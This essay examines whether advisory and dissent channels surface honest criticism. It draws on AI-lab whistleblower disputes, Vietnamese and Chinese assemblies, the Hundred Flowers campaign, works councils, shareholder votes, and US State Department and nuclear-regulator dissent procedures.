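Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign an agreement that would have barred him for life from disparaging the company. He refused because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, credit the coverage and write that the law had offered him little protection.

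KKC's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* mentions other employees, anonymous clients of KKC, who had broken such agreements or refused their vested equity so they could speak freely. KKC is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject.

The dispute over restrictions on criticism soon widened to include confidentiality. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In July, insiders objected that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such disclosures, and published its policy on raising concerns that October. The Institute for Law & AI says the controversy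 over the exit paperwork helped persuade employees and lawmakers that the industry needed new legislation.

Resigning normally leaves people freer to speak, because their manager can no longer punish them. OpenAI's agreements gave the company leverage over people even after they left. They also made praise from former employees less informative. When someone praises the company after signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it, listeners cannot tell whether they mean it or are protecting their shares.

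Kokotajlo's refusal to sign made his concern believable because it put so much money at risk. But some who signed may have been just as worried and had children or a mortgage to think about.

An agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. The office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. So a company that drops such a clause also needs to tell everyone who signed it, including people who left years ago.

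### Punishments that are hard to prove

Some staff at AI developers expect milder consequences than dismissal if they report a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has interviewed current and former employees. One expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" but probably not termination. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. AIWI selected these quotations for a campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies, so they don't show how common such views are.

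Lawsuits mostly record the more obvious forms of retaliation, such as firing, because an employee whose manager stops inviting her to planning meetings is unlikely to sue. The high rate of firing in the False Claims Act suits is therefore consistent with evidence of subtler retaliation. An employee may find the prospect of being excluded almost as discouraging as the prospect of being fired, and a policy that forbids retaliation will do little to reassure her if she could never prove it happened.

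Promises of protection may backfire. Florida Atlantic University describes an experiment by Wainberg and Perreault in which spelling out protections against retaliation could make people more afraid. A hotline page that promises not to demote, harass or dismiss anyone also reminds readers that these things could happen to them.

Employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job have more to fear from retaliation. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) criticises a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for not expressly protecting immigration or visa status. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concerns a different group of workers, but it links immigration enforcement to fewer worker complaints and worse workplace safety. A visa holder at an AI developer may need to be far more certain than a citizen in the same job before she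 reports anything.

The labour market for AI researchers can make speaking up either safer or riskier. Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for causing trouble could struggle to get hired at most of the places where she might want to work. But competitors may still make her offers because her skills are rare. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers, who found new jobs after about a year on average. Half of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones, but 35% of the whistleblowers had changed industry. A safety researcher who had to leave the AI industry would lose access to the models she was worried about.

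### What staff tell outside reviewers

Some research from other industries suggests that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on this research to discuss reviews in which an independent party checks whether an AI developer follows its own safety rules. The paper has no interviews or survey data from AI developers.

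Employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers. Homewood et al. mention fear of retaliation from colleagues as well as managers, and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. They also cite an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared the reward. A model launch that raises the value of everyone's shares is also a shared reward, so a researcher who tells a reviewer about a skipped test may anger the whole team.

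Employees may also fear that talking to a reviewer breaches their confidentiality agreements. Even an employee who trusts her managers may hesitate to put a concern on record, because if a review shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court might later treat this as evidence of negligence.

Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting and a clear statement of what employees may tell the reviewer. These steps address fear and legal uncertainty, but not the belief that reporting is futile. To change that belief, staff need to see the company act on a review's findings. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. Such incentives could easily backfire if they depend on the review's findings, because a team that would lose its bonus for skipping a test has one more reason not to mention that it did.

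### Reports from other motives

Personal stakes can also lead people to report too much. An employee may exaggerate a danger because she resents her manager, opposes the company's purpose or wants public attention. Transformer notes that companies sometimes dispute that a person is a whistleblower and describe them as merely disgruntled. That label is convenient for a company with something to hide, but some employees do hold grudges.

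Protection from retaliation can itself give people a motive to report. AIWI wants the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help employees who cannot prove why their manager punished them. It would also give someone who expects to lose her job for poor work a reason to look for a safety concern to report before that happens.

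Researchers have studied money more closely than any other motive. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The 2009 draft of *Who Blows the Whistle* estimates that people with a monetary incentive, such as healthcare employees who could claim these rewards, were 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Critics worry that rewards attract baseless claims, and Heese and colleagues found that only 30% of the suits in their sample ended in a settlement.

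*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a later version of the study, gives a more favourable picture. It examined court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue. The number of suits rose, and so did the share that the government chose to join. If the extra suits had been mostly baseless, that share should have fallen. A selfish motive is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a report, particularly if the reporter hands over test results that someone else can check.

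Very large rewards for whistleblowing can do damage by changing how colleagues treat each other. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Zheng suggesting that whistleblowing declines once rewards rise too high, because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. Something similar could happen at an AI developer that offers no rewards. If a team suspects one of its members of talking to journalists, the others may stop showing her their test results, and she will have less to report to anyone, including the chief executive.

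## Do consultative assemblies in authoritarian states reveal dissent?

People who criticise an authoritarian government have more to fear than employees who criticise their employer, because the government can imprison them as well as end their careers. Even so, most authoritarian states have a national assembly, and in some of them members question ministers in public, though the rulers can ignore what they say. If non-binding consultation can reveal unwelcome opinions there, it should be more likely to do so in a company.

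### Why a ruler might want to hear criticism

A ruler who hears only praise cannot know which policies are failing or which provinces are close to revolt. Local officials may not tell him, because they would be reporting their own failures.

A ruler may also want to give potential opponents a limited say, which political scientists call co-optation. *Nodding or Needling* (Malesky and Schuler, 2010) explains the theory. A ruler who relies too heavily on force comes to depend on his army and police, whose leaders could turn against him. It is safer to give influential outsiders seats in an assembly, where they can bargain over policy without starting protests.

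The ruler's power to punish makes people's answers unreliable. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the harder they try to look loyal, and the less he can learn from what they say. Suppose he asks a hundred officials whether they support him, and sixty would say yes if criticism carried no risk. If he has recently jailed a few critics, all hundred may say yes, just as they would if he had ninety-five true supporters. He could promise not to punish honest answers, but nobody could force him to keep that promise.

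### How one brave person can end a silence

These officials engage in what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of how other people or the authorities would react. Pretending to agree goes further than staying silent, and it misleads the other officials as well as the ruler. A dissatisfied official who sees ninety-nine colleagues applauding may conclude that she alone is dissatisfied.

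Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Suppose ten people privately oppose a policy, and each will say so once enough others have. The number of others a person needs is her threshold. In this group, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks regardless, but everyone else needs at least two others to have spoken, so nobody joins her.

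If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and her threshold falls to 1, she joins the first speaker. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 2. That makes three, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken, even though nobody's opinion of the policy has changed.

Before the change, a ruler who counted critics would have found one in ten, and could not have told whether the other nine were content. Researchers can ask about risky opinions using methods such as list experiments, which hide each person's answer. But all ten people opposed the policy both before and after the change, so even a perfect count of opinions would have given him no warning unless he also knew their thresholds.

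A ruler therefore cares a great deal about who else hears a complaint. When he alone hears it, he learns something at little risk, but when other dissatisfied people hear it too, they become more likely to speak out. He might tolerate a remark in a closed meeting and punish the same remark on television.

### Which delegates criticise ministers in Vietnam

Vietnam's Communist Party allows no rival parties, but members of the National Assembly question ministers twice a year in sessions that state television broadcasts at least in part. Malesky and Schuler analysed four of these sessions from the assembly that took office in 2007, in which 162 of the 493 delegates asked 776 questions. They classed 31% of the questions as critical, meaning that they passed negative judgement on a minister, a ministry or the government.

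Two-thirds of the delegates asked no questions. Fear may explain some of this silence, but Malesky and Schuler cite a count from 1988–89 in which 36% of British members of parliament asked no oral questions, even though they had a question hour every week.

Who did the criticising is more revealing. Government, party and military bodies in Hanoi had nominated about a third of the delegates and sent them to run in the provinces, sometimes in ones the delegates had never visited. Provincial authorities had nominated the rest. Each group included full-time delegates and others who attended only the assembly's sessions. Malesky and Schuler estimated how much each kind of delegate would ask, after adjusting for differences such as age, career and province.

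| Delegate | Questions over four sessions | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full-time | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local nominee, part-time | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central nominee, part-time | 0.9 | 10% |
| Central nominee, full-time | 0.9 | 9% |

The full-time local nominees ran offices in their provinces and received petitions from voters, so they had complaints to pass on. The full-time central nominees mostly held committee posts in Hanoi and knew policy well, but their careers depended on the people they would have been criticising. Delegates also tended to ask more questions, or more critical ones, if they came from the south, were not party members, or represented provinces that needed little money from Hanoi.

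The critical shares count silent delegates as zero. When Malesky and Schuler left those delegates out, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Independence from Hanoi may therefore affect whether a delegate speaks more than what she says.

Delegates who narrowly won their seats asked a larger share of critical questions. But this link disappeared when criticism was measured by how severe four Vietnamese journalists rated each question. Malesky and Schuler suggest that delegates in close seats may criticise often, partly to impress voters, while avoiding the harshest criticism.

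Leaders could learn something from these sessions. During the economic crisis of March 2008, 58% of the questions to the finance minister were critical, compared with fewer than a quarter of those to the ministers of agriculture and industry. Officials sometimes changed policy in response. After delegates asked about cheating in university entrance exams, the education authorities merged those exams with the school-leaving exams to make them easier to supervise.

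But criticism changed little on matters the leadership considered important. Many delegates strongly objected to a plan to merge Hà Tây province into Hanoi, but the government won the vote with the support of delegates who had said nothing. Leaders can tolerate complaints from a minority if they know that the silent majority will vote with them.

Malesky and Schuler argue that leaders can adjust the amount of criticism through an assembly's rules. Local control over nominations, contested elections and full-time posts produce more critics, and leaders can restrict all three. Malesky and Schuler say that establishing whether Vietnam's leaders wrote the rules for this purpose would take more archival research.

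### What happened when delegates became easier to watch

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) tested how delegates behave when the public can follow them more closely. Television already showed parts of the sessions, but finding out what a particular delegate had said meant searching transcripts of two hundred pages or more.

In 2010 the researchers picked 144 of 462 delegates at random and worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to publish a web page for each. Each page had a scorecard, updated daily during the session, that counted the delegate's speeches, questions and critical questions and compared them with other delegates' totals. The pages drew more than 1.3 million views. The remaining 318 delegates were the comparison group.

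On average, the publicity made no detectable difference. But the researchers expected it to matter more where more people could read the pages, so they also looked at how common internet subscriptions were in each delegate's province. Their estimate of how publicity changed the number of questions a delegate asked comes to roughly:

change in questions = 0.27 − 0.18 × (internet subscriptions per 100 people)

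In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per hundred people, publicity reduced the number of questions a delegate asked by about one. It also lowered the share of questions that were critical by more than 12 percentage points. However, publicised delegates in well-connected provinces gave more speeches on draft laws, where they could show effort without confronting a minister.

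Publicised delegates were also about 10% less likely to keep their seats at the 2011 election. Part of the difference arose before the vote, when the authorities renominated fewer of them. Voters do not seem to have been responsible, because turnout and spoiled ballots showed no sign of a protest against these delegates. In the comparison group, delegates who asked more questions won larger shares of the vote, but there was no such advantage among the publicised delegates.

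Malesky and colleagues conclude that leaders reward criticism in a sheltered setting but punish it once the public can easily follow it. They urge caution about the election results because delegates who saw the danger had probably already censored themselves, leaving a small, non-random group who kept asking questions.

*Sunshine works* (Anderson, 2013), a critique from the World Bank, uses the same results to argue that publicity helps. Anderson finds that the results predict a positive but statistically insignificant effect for the conditions in which more than 80% of delegates work. Both sides can draw on the same data because the formula gives a positive number in any province with fewer than about 1.5 subscriptions per hundred people, and the average delegate's province had about 1.3.

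Anderson also objects that the publicised delegates differed from the others before the experiment began, and that critical speech was more common where more people had internet access. Malesky and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for their results. The provinces with the most internet access may have unusually ambitious leaders, who could have told their delegates to keep quiet. The experiment gives little reason to expect publicity to make advisers bolder. The evidence that publicity silences them is weaker, because it depends on comparing provinces that differ in many other ways.

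For part of the theory behind the experiment, Malesky and colleagues draw on a model by the economist Andrea Prat, who was interested in how openness affects the candour of boards advising chief executives. If outsiders can watch an adviser but understand the subject less well than she does, she may give conventional advice even when she knows something better.

Closed meetings avoid this problem but hide any dissent from the public. Sa Huỳnh (2026), in *Việt Nam National Assembly*, describes a move from the closed-door sessions provided for in law to "private meetings", which also exclude the press and the public. Delegates may speak more freely in such meetings, but citizens cannot find out whether they do or whether ministers answer them.

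### Permitted complaints in China

China has nearly 2.8 million delegates in about 40,000 people's congresses, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses?* (2025). Voters directly elect only the delegates at the two lowest of the five levels. Manion explains in *Authoritarian Parochialism* that even at these levels, committees led by the Communist Party vet the candidates, and nobody may campaign.

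The Diplomat reports that researchers have found delegates chosen in this way speaking up for their constituents' interests within strictly policed limits. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Rory Truex called this "representation within bounds". Delegates can pursue everyday problems, but they avoid questions about the party's hold on power.

Childcare is one permitted subject. After one annual session of the national congress, supporters of a tax deduction for childcare calculated that it would have little effect on the government's finances. The finance ministry reviewed the idea several times, and parents can now deduct the cost of care for children up to age three.

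Leaders can use discussions like this to learn what families are struggling with, but not how many delegates would prefer a different system of government. Lively debate about childcare may even mislead leaders if they assume that delegates who complain freely about childcare would also complain about the system.

Outsiders can rarely check whether officials respond to delegates. Only one province, Hainan, used to publish all of its delegates' proposals with the government's replies. NPC Observer's *May 2025* (2025), a newsletter about the national congress, reported that the number of bills from delegates was falling. Such a decline, like a lack of safety reports at a company, could mean either that people have fewer complaints or that they have stopped voicing them.

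### Whose disagreement appears in an assembly?

A delegate may raise a complaint because her voters want her to or because the leadership does. Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) point out in *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?* that researchers still disagree about what makes legislators in single-party states responsive. The motive affects what leaders can learn, because if delegates speak only on subjects the leadership has told them to raise, the leadership hears about problems it already suspected.

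Russia's parliament sometimes makes significant changes to government bills. Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, proposes that these changes can result from disputes within the executive that the cabinet failed to settle before it sent the bill to parliament, and so don't necessarily show that legislators opposed the government and won. Rival factions in the government can use the parliamentary stage to find out what the others are doing and hold them to their agreements.

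Noble supports this argument with statistics and case studies from Russia and data from other countries. Where he is right, heavy amendments to a bill are evidence of conflict among the rulers but reveal little about what legislators think.

The same doubt applies to one of the Vietnamese assembly's boldest decisions. In June 2010, during the session that Malesky and colleagues used for their experiment, delegates rejected the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway, with 38% in favour, 42% against and the rest abstaining. The assembly had never before rejected legislation sponsored by a prime minister or president. Delegates may simply have disliked the plan, or they may have felt free to reject it because party leaders disagreed about it.

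Schuler, who co-wrote both of the earlier Vietnamese studies, later argued that the assembly serves to display unity more than to gather information. His *United Front* opens with an event from November 2010 that seems to contradict him. A little-known delegate called for a vote of no confidence in the prime minister after a state-owned company ran up debts of more than $4 billion. But state-run media had already leaked stories about the debt. Raising a scandal that state media have covered probably takes less courage than revealing a new one, and it gives the leadership less information.

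In the 2010 results, delegates spoke more when they depended less on Hanoi, which would be odd if leaders scripted the whole performance. Leaders could still decide which subjects are safe and let delegates choose what to say about them. The assembly could then inform leaders about prices or exams while hiding how much support they have.

### The Hundred Flowers Campaign

In 1956 the Chinese leader Mao Zedong invited intellectuals to speak more freely, under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom, let a hundred schools of thought contend". Few took the risk at first, because the party had punished critics before. Mao encouraged them again in a speech in February 1957, and that spring party officials held meetings where they urged people to voice their complaints.

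By May people were speaking openly, and some had moved from criticising individual officials to criticising the party's monopoly on power. In June the party turned against them, and in the Anti-Rightist Campaign that followed, the authorities labelled more than half a million people "rightists". Many lost their jobs, and some went to labour camps.

The slow start and sudden rush resemble the threshold example. Each critic who spoke out and was not harmed made criticism look safer to the next. But people had criticised the party under their own names, so the authorities knew whom to punish.

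Mao later claimed that he had planned this from the start to lure snakes out of their holes, and some historians believe him. Others think he expected mild criticism, was shocked by what he heard, and invented the story of a trap afterwards to hide his mistake. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 had just shown what could happen to a communist government that ignored discontent, which gave him a plausible reason to want honest complaints. His own account is poor evidence, since a leader in his position would rather claim to have set a trap than admit a mistake.

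When the party published the February speech in June, it added tests for what criticism was acceptable. People who had spoken in May could not have known where the limits would be.

If Mao was sincere at first, the episode is more troubling for anyone deciding whether to speak when invited. A cautious person might detect a trap, but would find it much harder to predict how a leader who honestly wants criticism will react to more of it than he expected.

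### How far the comparison with companies goes

A company's staff are much safer than Mao's critics were. They can resign, sue their employer or talk to a journalist, and the employer cannot imprison them. A chief executive also has more ways than a dictator to discover discontent. If nobody complains internally, she may still learn about a problem from a lawsuit or a newspaper.

The Vietnamese delegates are a closer match to employees. In the experiment, they appear to have risked a nomination or a promotion, and employers can withhold similar rewards. If Malesky and colleagues interpret their results correctly, fairly ordinary career penalties were enough to discourage criticism.

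An internal safety council could easily end up with members like the full-time central nominees. The chief executive would naturally appoint experienced people who understand the company, but they might also depend on her for promotion. She might hear more criticism from members elected by their colleagues for a fixed term, particularly if those members have time to collect complaints from other staff.

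Companies also have to decide who can see a complaint. When a researcher posts her concern where all her colleagues can read it, others who share it learn that they are not alone. But the post may leak, and a company, unlike Vietnam's government, cannot order newspapers to ignore it. Executives may therefore react more harshly to a post that thousands of employees can read than to the same words in a private message.

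A company can also have representation within bounds. Staff might argue freely about test schedules and computing budgets while nobody asks whether the company should build the model at all. An executive who hears those arguments could easily conclude that her staff would tell her if they had deeper objections.

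## Advisory bodies and dissent channels in companies and public agencies

Companies and public agencies in democracies also ask for advice they are free to ignore, and outsiders can more easily find out what became of it. In Finland, staff representatives with few formal powers seem to have prevented some layoffs. American diplomats have had an official dissent channel for half a century, but there are few known cases in which it changed a policy.

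### Why companies prefer weak councils

A works council is a body of staff representatives, usually elected, whom management must inform and consult. Most Western European countries require councils in companies above a certain size (Freeman and Lazear, 1995, *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*). In Germany, councils also decide some matters jointly with management (co-determination), but management has the final say on others.

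Most managers interviewed for that research called councils valuable, yet governments have to require them. Freeman and Lazear argue that this is because a council changes how a company's gains are divided as well as how large they are.

A hypothetical company has $100 million to divide between owners and staff, and the owners keep 90%. A weak council improves some decisions and raises the total to $110 million, but it also strengthens the staff's bargaining position, so the owners keep 84%, or $92.4 million. A strong council raises the total to $120 million and leaves the owners 70%, or $84 million. The owners will choose the weak council, although the strong one creates more wealth. If running a council costs $4 million, they will choose to have none, because 84% of the remaining $106 million is about $89 million, less than the $90 million they would keep without a council. Staff, in contrast,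 would choose a council with more power than is good for the company as a whole.

American companies tried voluntary councils in the 1920s. At their peak, these covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Employers consulted the councils but did not let them see the company's financial records. Workers complained that the councils had no real power, and some managers that workers did not truly cooperate. Most companies eventually abandoned them. When the economy worsened, many employers took back what little power they had granted and cut wages and jobs unilaterally. A safety council that depends on a chief executive's support could disappear just as easily when a competitor pulls ahead.

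### What staff will tell a council

Staff may also keep useful information from an employer who could use it against them. Freeman and Lazear give the example of a company that asks workers how much pay they would give up for a benefit. If the benefit is childcare, some workers might give up $5,000 a year for it and others only $1,000. If the company charges each worker the amount they name, everyone will say $1,000, and the company won't learn how much the benefit is worth to them. Workers will answer honestly only if they have some say over what the company does with the answer.

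A safety team at an AI developer could face the same problem. If it found a way to run its tests in half the time, it would want to run twice as many. But if it expected leadership to halve the testing period instead, it would have a reason not to report the discovery. A council with no control over the schedule could not reassure the team unless leadership had committed in advance not to shorten the testing period.

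Councils pass information from management to staff as well as from staff to management. Employers have a motive to exaggerate the company's troubles to make staff work harder, and staff who know this may disbelieve a true warning. Representatives who have seen the accounts can confirm that the warning is true. Several managers cited workers' responses to possible plant closures as an example of how councils help a company. One said councils were especially good at delivering bad news and were more credible than management.

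How members are chosen affects which opinions a council passes on to leadership. Suppose 30% of a company's staff oppose a release. If everyone votes for a slate of five representatives, the other 70% can fill every seat. If the company instead picks five people at random, as for a jury, the chance that at least one of them opposes the release is 83%. Opponents also have a 16% chance of holding a majority on the council, which would mislead leadership into thinking that most staff oppose the release. Elected members have more reason to find out what their colleagues think, since they may want to be re-elected. But Freeman and Lazear warn that people with minority views or a dislike of their jobs are especially likely to run.

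### Staff representatives in Finland

The effect of consultation alone is usually hard to isolate, because countries that require it tend to give staff other powers at the same time. Finland is an unusually clear case. A law that took effect in 1991 gave staff a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, and left each company and its staff to negotiate the form. If they could not agree, staff could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management body that the company chose. In the early years, most representatives sat with the management team, where almost none could vote.

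*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the threshold, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% more in the companies the law covered, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The rate at which workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or stopped working altogether fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. The law had no clear effect on how many people quit, and no effect on sick leave or profit margins.

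The fall in job losses suggests that representatives influenced management's decisions without having the power to force them. It happened during a severe recession, when representatives most wanted to discuss avoiding layoffs. They may have told managers about alternatives the managers had missed. Or managers may have used them to convince staff that the company really was in trouble, so that staff would accept other sacrifices. The employment data are consistent with both explanations, but only the first involves leadership learning something from staff.

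In a 2020 survey of 111 of these representatives, fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment, though some thought they had a say on working conditions. One representative told an interviewer that "everything comes already decided". Only a fifth of the people contacted answered the survey, and practice may have changed since the 1990s. Still, the decision to release an AI model is much closer to those strategic decisions than to decisions about working conditions.

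### When boards act on advisory votes

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote, but the board can usually ignore the result even if a majority votes in favour. Levit and Malenko's model, described earlier, is about whether such votes convey what shareholders think. Researchers can measure how boards respond by counting how often boards act on the votes.

Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders*, examined 620 non-binding shareholder proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. After 2002, boards implemented more than 40% of them, almost twice the earlier rate. By then, corporate scandals had set off an intense wave of shareholder activism, according to Ferri's *'Low-Cost' Shareholder Activism*, so directors may have worried more about the votes.

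Boards were more likely to act when the vote was more lopsided or the proposer more influential, and the type of proposal also mattered. The usual indicators of good corporate governance made no apparent difference. This suggests that boards respond mainly to pressure, and that good design alone may not make them listen.

Much of that pressure exists because shareholders also elect the directors. Under the older plurality rule, an unopposed director could keep the seat with a single vote in favour. *Does the Director Election System Matter?* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2013) found that boards became more responsive after companies switched to requiring a majority. The asset manager Vanguard said its funds would generally vote against directors who ignored a majority-backed proposal that the funds had supported, according to the governance blog post *Vanguard* (2023). According to PRI, an investor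 network that promotes responsible investment, several influential bodies expect boards to engage with shareholders once 20% have voted against the board's recommendation.

Making votes binding leads to more action, but sometimes in a weaker form. In *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment*, Cuñat, Lü and Wu studied changes in the law that made shareholder votes binding on one subject, the majority rule for electing directors. Managers began adopting the rule before shareholders could propose it, and chose versions that left managers more control.

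Employees, unlike shareholders, usually have no vote on who sits on the board. If 80% of staff say in a survey that they want to postpone a launch, leadership can ignore the result without risking a board seat. The closest thing staff have to the power to vote directors out is their ability to leave.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

A dissent procedure lets an employee take a disagreement about policy past her own managers to senior officials. The best known is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, created during the Vietnam War after the department's leaders found that they were not getting accurate reports from the field and that leaks were increasing.

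People inside the State Department argued from the start about what the dissent channel should require. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2023), the head of the Open Forum, an internal discussion group, objected to the proposed procedures because they did not require the department to act on a dissent. When the department officially created the channel in April 1972, it put its policy planning staff in charge of the messages.

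State Department employees who are American citizens may use its Dissent Channel to disagree with substantive foreign policy, but not to raise personnel matters unrelated to policy. Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), staff were to protect dissenters' identities. Dissenters can normally expect a reply within 60 days, though it need not address their argument. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that replies commonly avoided the merits. Several former employees said that recent replies might simply restate existing policy.

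Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with twenty years' experience, used the channel to challenge American political strategy in Iraq. He remembers hearing that the National Security Council had discussed his message, but does not remember receiving a formal reply. Much later, policy planning staff told him informally that the memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Some people near the top evidently thought he had a point, but because nobody told him so at the time, he had little reason to think it was worth trying again.

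Some dissents have had more effect. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes argued that the State Department's division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan was confusing. According to the diplomats' association that gave him an award, his message led the department's leaders to reconsider their approach. The Foreign Service Journal also argues that dissents have influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. This may well be true, but it would be very hard to verify, because an official who changes her mind over several years has many other reasons to do so.

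Few diplomats use the channel. The Foreign Service Journal reports an average of almost nine messages a year over one long period, with a record of 33 in 1977. Some people told POGO that diplomats avoided it because they feared for their careers, in a service that dismisses those who aren't promoted in time. Some former senior officials suggested to POGO that employees were comfortable disagreeing less formally.

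A similar channel at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, offers a rough test of the second explanation. Both the agency's employees and contractors' staff could use it. Former leaders of the agency recalled a handful of messages a year at most, and one thought this was because employees could easily reach leadership in other ways. But contractors' staff, who outnumbered employees, had no such access, and POGO points out that they did not use the channel much either. So easy access is probably not the main reason for the low use. Poor publicity is another possible reason, since even the agency's website hardly mentioned the channel.

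### A thousand signatures

In early 2017 more than a thousand State Department employees signed a single dissent against President Trump's first travel ban on several Muslim-majority countries. The signatures showed that many employees shared the objection, which a message from one diplomat could not have done, and signing as a group was presumably safer than writing alone.

After the memo leaked, the president's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". He treated the memo as a question of loyalty, which made it easy to avoid its arguments. Bethany Milton, its main author, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, but believed that one person she knew had suffered retaliation and quietly retired.

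Department policy forbids retaliation, but earlier cases would not have reassured the signers. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but imposed no penalty on the ambassador, who stayed in office for three more years. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had opposed her over a visa. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

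By 2026 diplomats were describing problems with ordinary reporting as well. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) draws on 1,061 responses to a survey of active diplomats. Some respondents said that reports from the field had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The association, which is the diplomats' union and a fierce critic of the administration, does not report how many said this. AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, relaying a New York Times report, adds that training for new employees no longer mentions the Dissent Channel, an omission that can weaken the channel without any change to its rules.

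### Nuclear regulators who disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a more demanding procedure in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. An employee or contractor who disagrees with a final decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of at least three people investigates. Where possible, the panel's members come from outside the managers' chain of command, and one should come from a list that the dissenter supplies. After agreeing on a summary of the dispute with the parties, the panel reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior official decides what to do with the report, and an employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top career official.

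Leadership can still reject the dissent, but must now investigate it first. Several cases have led the agency to change or clarify its policies. In 2019 an employee who had questioned the agency's approach to reactor fuel lost his case and appealed. The agency clarified its policies, and the official who heard the appeal thanked him for several "important changes" to its processes.

Most differing professional opinion cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. In 2006 the agency added a lighter procedure, non-concurrence, which lets staff object to a document before the agency approves it. Staff used non-concurrence almost fifteen times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with about three times a year for differing professional opinions. A researcher worried about a model that her company will release in nine days would only have time to object to the draft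 decision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has surveyed dissenters about what happened to them afterwards. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as changed responsibilities or exclusion from meetings. In an earlier survey about non-concurrence, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting (Government Executive, *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 2014). Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing opinions, wrote that managers had left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert.

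These figures come from very small groups and record what people believed had happened. A manager might give a dissenter a poor review for an unrelated reason, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer a survey. But employees can fear retaliation without proof that it occurs, as the agency has acknowledged. In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

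The procedure cannot be blamed for all of this fear. In 2013 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had no dissent channel outside the normal chain of command, and only a third of its employees said in a survey that it was safe to speak up and challenge things. This suggests that staff can be afraid to speak up even where no such procedure exists. The two surveys used different questions, so the results do not prove that the nuclear regulator's staff were braver.

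Two other agencies make dissent harder to dismiss. At the Department of Energy, an official needs a more senior official's approval to depart from a review panel's recommendation. NASA usually pauses a decision while someone contests it. Managers may go ahead anyway, but they must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. An AI developer could adopt NASA's rule without giving staff a veto. An executive who had to accept a risk personally might read a researcher's report more carefully.

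### Who else gets to read a dissent

Publicity causes much the same problem for these agencies as it did for Vietnam's delegates. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, told POGO that people sometimes will not write the truth about politically charged questions if they fear it will become public.

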